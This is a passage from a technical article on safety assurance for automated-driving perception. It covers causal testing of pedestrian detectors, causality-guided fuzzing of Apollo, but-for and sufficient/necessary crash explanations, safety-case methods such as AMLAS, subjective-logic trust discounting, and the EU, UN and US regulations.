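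The demand that a pedestrian detector use only causes of the right answer makes no sense if taken literally, because no feature of an image causes a pedestrian to be there. The demand therefore needs restating for detectors. A driving policy should respond to the causes of correct braking, but a detector has to infer a cause from its effect, because the person in the road causes the pattern of pixels. In the training data, the image also causes the label, since an annotator looks at the image before drawing the box, but the car has to avoid the actual person.

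A workable causal requirement is that the detector should respond to features that the person produces, such as the outline, moving legs or clothing, and not to features that often accompany people but have another origin, such as stripes. Engineers can test this by changing the person and the background separately. On every background in the ODD, the detector should find the person when they are present and detect nobody when they are absent.

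Requiring a model to rely on cues with a causal basis does not guarantee reliability. A pedestrian's shadow has a causal basis in this sense, because the person produces it, but a detector that relied on shadows would fail under a cloudy sky. A cue without a causal basis might still work on every street the car ever uses.

### Searching for crashes with a causal graph

Some methods infer a causal graph from recordings by adding assumptions about the data. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents Causal-Fuzzer, a testing tool built on such a method. The tool searches for simulated situations in which Baidu's Apollo 7.0 collides with another vehicle or fails to reach its destination.

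Causal-Fuzzer divides the area within 50 metres of the car into 32 cells. For each moment of a drive, it records which cells contain a vehicle, whether the car is accelerating, braking or turning, and whether a collision occurs. From these records it infers a graph of links from traffic to the car's actions, and from both to violations. It then estimates how strongly each vehicle affects the outcome. When it creates a new test, it is more likely to alter the paths of the influential vehicles. In half the cases it makes random changes instead, to keep the search from becoming too narrow.

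The underlying method assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise:

xᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ + eᵢ

Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link from variable j to variable i, and eᵢ is the noise. If the noise terms are independent and not normally distributed, and no common cause is missing, the direction of each causal link can be determined from the data. These assumptions fit poorly here because the recorded variables are all either 0 or 1, which a weighted sum plus continuous noise would not produce. Unrecorded common causes can also lead to wrong conclusions with this method, as they can with others.

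Tang and colleagues compared the tool with random testing and two established tools on four types of road situation, with two ten-hour runs for each. The table gives averages.

| Measure | Random testing | AV-Fuzzer | DoppelTest | Causal-Fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 7.5 | 36.4 | 42.4 | 98.4 |
| Distinct combinations of causal links that end in a violation | 5.6 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 12.9 |
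| Scenarios until the first violation | 78.8 | 93.4 | 71.5 | 32.1 |

Tang and colleagues report that Causal-Fuzzer improved the variety of violations by 134 percent over DoppelTest. The gain is about 90 percent over AV-Fuzzer, which did better than DoppelTest on that measure. The measure also favours Causal-Fuzzer, because it counts combinations of links in the inferred graphs, and Causal-Fuzzer deliberately searches for new ones.

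The count of violations is more convincing. It fell from 98.4 to 52.6 when Tang and colleagues replaced the targeted changes with random ones, so choosing influential vehicles clearly helps. But a tool can find crashes without a correct causal graph if it picks vehicles whose position tends to precede a crash. Ranking vehicles by correlation, or by distance from the car, might work almost as well. Some of the collisions were also another vehicle's fault, and the tests involved no pedestrians.

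### Whether a component caused a crash

Investigators often use a but-for test to determine whether a crash would have happened without the fault. For a learned component, they reproduce the crash in a replay, replace the faulty output with a correct one and rerun the rest of the software. If the car now stops in time, the fault was a cause.

An investigator testing whether a missed detection caused harm has to specify whether the outcome is the collision itself or its severity. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a man steps out 20 metres ahead, and the detector misses him. With a correct detection, the car would start braking after 0.3 seconds at 7 metres per second squared and stop after about 18 metres, so the miss caused the collision. If he had stepped out 15 metres ahead, the car would have hit him even with a correct detection, but at about 23 km/h. In that case the miss would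 not have caused the collision, but would have made it far more severe.

The replay also has to include how other road users would have reacted. If the car brakes earlier than it did in reality while the van behind it follows its recorded path, the van may run into it. In *AETHER* (2026), a testbed for automated driving, four driving models drove among vehicles that followed their recorded paths. The models had 200 collisions with other vehicles in which they were not at fault, and 98 percent of these were rear-end collisions. When the traffic reacted to the models, the rate of collisions that were not their fault fell by 0.28 per drive (95% interval 0.20 to 0.38), while the rate of collisions that were their fault did not clearly change. Sudden braking does not explain the difference, because the models had braked harder than 4 metres per second squared before only 6 percent of the collisions.

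The but-for test gives the wrong answer when a crash has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the detector misses a man who is away from any crossing, and the planner has a bug that makes it ignore people away from crossings. Correcting either component alone would not prevent the crash, so an investigator who tests one at a time would clear both.

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of explanation for a crash. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of scene elements that reproduces the crash when everything else is removed. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal from the full scene prevents the crash. "Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would have the same effect.

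In one example, a simulated car with a neural controller crashes on a track with obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. The car therefore still crashes if only obstacle 3 is removed, but not if 1 and 3 are both removed. Similarly, the detector and the planner together form a necessary explanation in the example above, so the developer needs to repair both.

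Checking every set of elements is impractical, because 20 elements have over a million combinations. Yaacov and colleagues use an approximation based on each element's degree of responsibility. An element's responsibility is 1 if changing it alone prevents the crash, ½ if one other change has to come first, ⅓ if two do, and so on. Obstacle 3 has a responsibility of ½. The method treats the controller as a black box, so an investigator could use it without access to a supplier's network. But it assumes that each obstacle can disappear without affecting the others. That holds on a track, whereas on a street, removing a parked van may also change where a pedestrian walks.

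### Automated crash analysis

Developers have begun to use AI models to look for the causes of crashes. *CorrectAD* (2025) gives a model the views from six cameras and the path that the driving system planned, then prompts it to judge whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused the collision. The model outputs yes or no with a confidence score, such as "Yes, 0.8". *CorrectAD* then prompts the model to identify the specific factor. The model does not rerun the scene with the suspected cause removed, so its output is a hypothesis that engineers still have to test.

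*CrashAgent* (2025) comes closer to a but-for test. It reconstructs crashes in simulation from NHTSA reports, assigns responsibility and generates a version in which one vehicle behaves differently and avoids the collision. This shows that different driving would have prevented the crash, but not which component would have had to work differently.

*CausalDriveBench* used Claude Opus 4.6 to identify what influenced the car in 3,189 short driving scenes, and human reviewers then corrected the results. They made changes in 46 percent of the scenes. Of their edits, 90 percent concerned whether something was a cause, and most often they rejected a cause the model had proposed. The prompts may explain some of the errors, and newer models may need fewer corrections. Still, an investigator should not accept a model's judgement about causes without a rerun.

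### Whether stable correlations are enough

A sceptic can argue that safety does not require a causal basis. Risk depends on how often each situation occurs and how likely harm is when it does, and neither quantity involves an intervention. If every crossing in the ODD has stripes and people nearly always cross there, a detector that relies on stripes may meet its acceptance criterion for years. A company also could never release a network with billions of weights if it first had to prove a causal basis for every relationship in it.

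Supporters of a causal basis can accept this and still object that nobody knows how often each situation will occur on next year's roads. A correlation is useful only while it holds, so the developer has to show that it will continue to hold. Suppose a detector finds 99 percent of people on striped crossings and 60 percent of people elsewhere, and 98 percent of the people in the test data are on striped crossings. It misses 1.8 percent of the people in the test data. If roadworks remove some crossings and the share of people on them falls to 70 percent, the detector misses 12.7 percent, about seven times as many, even though the software has not changed.

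Engineers can make the disagreement easier to resolve by calculating how far the correlation can weaken. If s is the share of people on stripes, the detector misses 0.40 − 0.39s of all people. To stay within SMIRK's limit of 7 percent, s must be at least about 85 percent. Engineers can obtain the detection rates of 99 percent with stripes and 60 percent without by testing the detector in both conditions. They can measure s in different towns, in different seasons and after resurfacing, using a sensor that doesn't depend on the detector. If s always stays well above 85 percent, the sceptic is right about this detector's average miss rate in this ODD, although people away from crossings still face a 40 percent chance of being missed.

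This calculation works only for correlations that somebody has thought of. For the others, the best evidence would come from comparing models that drive equally well under familiar conditions but respond differently to edited inputs. Researchers would fix the scoring in advance and test all the models in new towns, weather and traffic. If the models that respond to the right features fail less often there, input tests help predict failures that ordinary driving scores do not. If they fail just as often across many such changes, requiring a causal basis adds little to safety.

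The results of *CausalDriveBench* give the sceptic only weak support. Accuracy on causal questions had almost no correlation with the error of the planned path (r = −0.1), and UniDrive-VLA, the model with the most accurate paths, came only seventh on the questions. But the benchmark tested only 13 models, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, which doesn't rule out a substantial correlation in either direction. The path errors also come from the same kind of recorded scenes that many driving models train on. A misleading correlation learned in training would still hold in those scenes, so a model could rely on it and still plan accurate paths.

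## What each property adds to a safety case

The evidence engineers need, causal or otherwise, depends on what they are trying to show. In a safety case, they break a broad claim, such as "this detector is safe enough for city streets", into smaller claims and support each with evidence. Assessors then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence.

Each kind of evidence supports a different claim and has its own defeaters. For example, a low crash rate is much weaker evidence once the company changes the software or moves the cars to another city.

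For the pedestrian detector, the evidence might look like this:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Possible metric | Agreed threshold | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rates | The fleet has injured few people where it has driven | Serious injuries to pedestrians per million miles | None for a detector; an indicative EU figure for deaths per hour for whole vehicles | Comes after release and often mixes software versions |
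| Explanation checks | Engineers searched for reliance on the wrong features and found none | Share of planted faults that the method finds | None | The explanation may be unfaithful |
| Repeatability | Test results describe the software and not one lucky run | Pass rate over repeated runs; flips between consecutive images | None | The detector may be consistently wrong |
| Causal tests | Detection depends on the person and not on the background | Share of scenes in which removing the person removes the detection and changing the background does not | None | Covers only the edits that somebody thought of |

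The lack of thresholds is a general problem. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, write that neither industry nor researchers agree on which evaluation methods are sufficient. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) add that it is often unclear how a metric relates to a safety requirement or what its target value should be. A supplier whose detector passes 99 percent of causal tests must therefore still justify why that is enough.

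### From a hazard to a requirement

AMLAS, from the University of York, is a method for building that argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Developers define what the component has to do in its vehicle, turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the model, and then justify the data, the training, the final tests and the installation. Each stage has a template argument that developers fill in with their own evidence. The data for the final tests must be independent of the development team.

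In their worked example, a detector must find a stop sign in 95 percent of images taken within 80 metres of it, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a non-existent sign in less than 1 percent of images. At ten images a second, a 1 percent rate would produce a false detection every ten seconds on average. The requirement is therefore safe only if the rest of the software requires detections in several images before it brakes.

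Paterson and colleagues then convert the three requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The detector must also reach this score in rain, fog and glare, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. Mean average precision combines missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes into one score, so two detectors that both score 0.90 can fail in different ways. Developers therefore have to show that a detector with this score also meets the three original requirements.

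AMLAS sets a minimum of one performance requirement and one robustness requirement, and this minimum does not include explainability or a causal basis. Repeatability matters during training, which is partly random, so developers train many candidate models, pick one and make the safety argument for that one. It matters again if the car's computer needs a compressed version of the network, because developers then have to repeat the final tests on that hardware. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that defining precise metrics for these requirements is still an open question.

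### From a weakness in the network to a hazard

Another way to organise the evidence is by what can go wrong inside the network. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car-parts maker Bosch list 14 "safety concerns", which are sources of weakness in neural networks. They link each concern to harm through a chain taken from ISO 21448. For example, a network that has never seen a new type of stop sign could misread it, causing the car to drive through the junction. The error would cause no harm if the network mistook the sign for another that also means "stop".

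Explainability corresponds to the listed concern "incomprehensibility", which weakens the safety argument because it leaves engineers with mostly statistical tests of a black box. Repeatability corresponds to "brittleness", which includes detections that flicker between consecutive images. Causality has no entry of its own, and spurious correlations come under other headings. In one example, a network detected a monkey as a person after researchers pasted a guitar onto the picture. Abrecht and colleagues also warn that two networks can perform equally well but have completely different hidden weaknesses, which causal tests are meant to reveal.

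Burton's *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) sorts the evidence into four categories: direct measurements of the failure rate, tests of particular weaknesses, checks that catch errors while the car is driving, and improvements to the design. Burton argues that no category is normally enough by itself. For example, if a detector misses 7 percent of pedestrians and a comparison with radar catches 90 percent of those misses, 0.7 percent of pedestrians remain undetected. But if the radar check catches only half of the misses beside parked cars, the 90 percent figure overstates the protection there. Burton therefore wants developers to show how well each check works for each type of error.

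Burton writes that heat maps and similar explainability methods may not measure anything that leads to errors, but they can increase confidence in other analyses, for instance by suggesting why a particular image caused a failure.

In Burton's title, "causal" refers to the chain that leads from a cause, such as a gap in the training data, to a weakness in the model, a wrong output and then a dangerous action by the car. It does not refer to what the network has learned. A team could complete much of this analysis without testing whether its detector responds to people or to crossing stripes. Burton's example analysis of a pedestrian detector includes spurious correlations, but lists them as a cause of false alarms. A detector that relies on stripes would also miss people away from crossings.

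Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, use "causal" in the same way. They trace how conditions such as fog or poor lighting can keep a self-parking car from detecting a pedestrian and so lead to a collision. An assessor who finds "causal analysis" in a safety case should check which kind it is.

### Discounting a loosely related metric

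A good score should count for less when it comes from the wrong test. Subjective logic, the form of probability behind the belief and uncertainty values in CUBICS, provides a way to calculate how much less. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, add "trust discounting", which gives a result less weight the less engineers trust the metric behind it.

If b and d are the belief and disbelief from the test, and t is the belief that the test is a trustworthy guide to the safety claim, then the discounted values are:

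belief = t × b, disbelief = t × d, uncertainty = 1 − t × (b + d)

In an invented example, the claim is that the detector will find a person the car has to brake for. The detector finds 980 of 1,000 people in a test, so b is 0.978 and d is 0.020. If the images come from the car's own camera on the streets where it will drive, the engineers might set t at 0.95. If the images are holiday photographs from the internet, they might set it at 0.6. The expected success rate is calculated as in CUBICS.

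| Test | Trust (t) | Belief | Uncertainty | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, car's own camera | 0.95 | 0.929 | 0.052 | 0.955 |
| 1,000 people, holiday photographs | 0.60 | 0.587 | 0.401 | 0.787 |
| 100,000 people, holiday photographs | 0.60 | 0.588 | 0.400 | 0.788 |

Using a hundred times as many holiday photographs barely changes the result, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the photographs being only weakly related to the road.

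The method has two weaknesses. Assessors must use their judgement to choose t, and one who chose 0.8 instead of 0.6 would get an expected rate of 0.88. Discounting also makes a poor detector look better. If the detector had found only 200 of the 1,000 people in the holiday photographs, a discount of 0.6 would raise its expected rate from 0.20 to 0.32. Assessors should therefore look at the uncertainty as well as the expected rate.

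The correction can be small when the evidence is realistic. In a traffic-sign example, Fraunhofer IKS, the German research institute where Herd works, lowers a measured detection rate of 98 percent to a cautious estimate of 96 percent. The estimate falls to about 95 percent after accounting for how well the model's confidence scores match its actual accuracy.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) extends the idea to cars in use. In tests before release, the detector found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 and almost no uncertainty. Herd and Heinemann added uncertainty by hand because the quality of the test data was in doubt. During simulated driving, a monitor checks whether the share of missed cones in each image exceeds a limit. Confidence rises gradually while the detector stays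 within the limit and drops at once when it doesn't. The simulator supplies the true position of every cone, but a real car would need another sensor or later human checks to find out what its detector had missed.

### SMIRK

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS in building the safety case for SMIRK, their simulated emergency-braking system. The case relies mainly on limits for measured performance. It addresses repeatability through the rule on runs of five images, which excludes both a detector whose detections come and go between images and one that misses the same person every time.

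None of these limits concerns explanations or causes. A detector could meet them all by relying on a feature of the simulated scenes other than the person, as long as that feature always appeared when a person did. The developers reduced this risk by varying the scenes systematically. With little extra work, they could reduce it further by using the simulator to produce the same scene with and without the person, and the same person against a different background, and including the results in the safety case as a causal test.

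SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images would not fill this gap, because it can only prevent braking and so cannot help when the system misses a pedestrian. It may also reject a correct detection of a person in an unusual setting. Burton warns that there may be no effective way to catch some missed detections during driving, in which case the design and the tests before release have to be better.

### SimLingo

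A driving model that takes spoken or written instructions needs additional claims in its safety case. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) outlines a safety case for SimLingo, which drives in the CARLA simulator using a camera, follows instructions in ordinary language and comments on what it is doing. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse while someone is standing behind it, so the case has to show that the model refuses dangerous instructions and follows safe ones. Yu and colleagues provide a reusable argument for each of these claims and apply the arguments to everyday situations such as intersections, overtaking and reversing.

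They list the commentary as one of SimLingo's five functions, but leave the use of explainability as a safety objective to future work. This order is sensible because driving models' text and planned paths often disagree. A comment such as "I am not reversing because someone is behind the car" would become safety evidence only after tests showed that the model's not reversing depended on the person.

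According to the argument, simulated vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly, but the paper does not specify how many times to repeat each test. A model that only occasionally obeys a dangerous instruction could therefore pass.

Yu and colleagues' two arguments suggest a causal test, though they do not propose one. An engineer could give the instruction "reverse" twice in the same scene, with and without a person behind the car. A model that refuses both times may simply be cautious, and one that obeys both times is dangerous. The test shows that the model's decision depends on the person only if it refuses when she is there and obeys when she is not.

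The safety case's main claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use under stated conditions, such as driving in CARLA. SimLingo consistently failed the parked-car test by Bulat and colleagues, which is a serious defeater because it shows that SimLingo can be dangerous no matter how well it handles instructions.

### What standards and regulations require

ISO/PAS 8800 gives developers a framework for the safety argument but few fixed requirements. In an August 2024 draft, ISO explains that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements on the process or the product. The draft sets out principles for a project's own assurance argument, covering categories of evidence, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative arguments, and regular re-evaluation once the cars are on the road. It also proposes a "causal model", but like Burton's, this is an account of where an AI system's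 weaknesses come from.

The draft makes explanations optional. An informative annex, which gives guidance rather than requirements, lists attention maps, saliency maps and interpretable internal features among the measures developers can choose. Developers should choose carefully, because attention was a poor guide to what mattered in PlanT 2.0. ISO 21448 goes somewhat further by recommending an analysis of interpretability.

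The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles (2022/1426) focuses on outcomes and the manufacturer's process. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, and the regulation gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death per three million hours, so the EU figure is roughly three times stricter. Authorities audit the safety concept and test the vehicle, and manufacturers who rely on simulation must show it is credible. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but most of the Act does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

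UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, combines an audit with physical tests. It also requires a recorder that stores when the system was switched on and off. This helps investigators establish whether the person or the system was driving, but not why a detector missed someone. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation on automated driving, based on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests and monitoring in use.

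The United States has no standard method for evaluating the safety of automated vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service. By July 2026, NHTSA had completed one rule on automated vehicles, which covers occupant protection in a crash, and was working on ten others. One of the ten would create a framework with performance thresholds, and another would set up a voluntary programme in which NHTSA evaluates vehicles. Companies must already report certain crashes if the automation was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. So most of the evidence the federal government requires specifically for automated driving is about outcomes.

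None of these EU, UN and US rules sets a pass mark for explainability or requires developers to show that a network has learned causal relationships. They require tests but do not limit how much a learned component may vary between identical runs.

### Where the properties depend on one another

Repeatability supports all the other evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that traditional safety cases assume that the same input produces the same output. A causal test needs either the same assumption or enough repeated runs to do without it. If a detector's output changes in 5 percent of identical reruns, and in 6 percent of runs after an engineer erases the stripes, erasing them may have had no effect.

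Explanations can suggest faults, which causal tests can then confirm. For example, a test might confirm that a pedestrian detector relies on crosswalk stripes. Outcome data then show how much that fault matters in practice, because they reflect how often people cross where there are no stripes and whether another sensor detects them.

### Where they conflict

An interpretable model can be safer than an opaque one that performs better overall, if engineers can identify the conditions in which it fails and avoid using it in them. Suppose an opaque detector misses 30 of 1,000 pedestrians, with no pattern that engineers can find. An interpretable detector misses 50, but engineers can see from its structure that 30 of those misses come from the 100 encounters with a low sun. If the developer switches the function off in low sun, the interpretable detector misses 20 of the remaining 900 pedestrians,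 or 2.2 percent, compared with 3 percent for the opaque one. The interpretable detector is then safer, provided that someone or something else can drive safely when the sun is low. If the function has to stay on in low sun, the opaque detector is safer.

Interpretability is also worthwhile only if it reveals something that simpler methods would miss. Sorting the test results by the sun's height would have exposed the same weakness in either detector. Paterson and colleagues accept that developers choose designs for reasons other than safety, including interpretability, but want them to show that the choice does not prevent the model from meeting its safety requirements.

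Making a model steadier can also have drawbacks. Abrecht and colleagues note that training a network to resist deliberately misleading images can reduce its performance on ordinary images or make it less robust to some other kinds of image damage. Greater numerical precision makes results easier to reproduce but slows the calculation, and they point out that a late detection can do the same harm as a wrong one.

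A detector with a better causal basis can also have a worse average result. The stripe-reliant detector from the earlier example missed 1.8 percent of people in its original test, while a second detector that ignores the stripes might miss 3 percent everywhere. The second detector would miss far fewer of the people who cross away from marked crossings, whatever their share, and its average miss rate would be lower once fewer than about 95 percent of people were on crossings. A developer who compares only the average miss rates in the original test would release the stripe-reliant detector.
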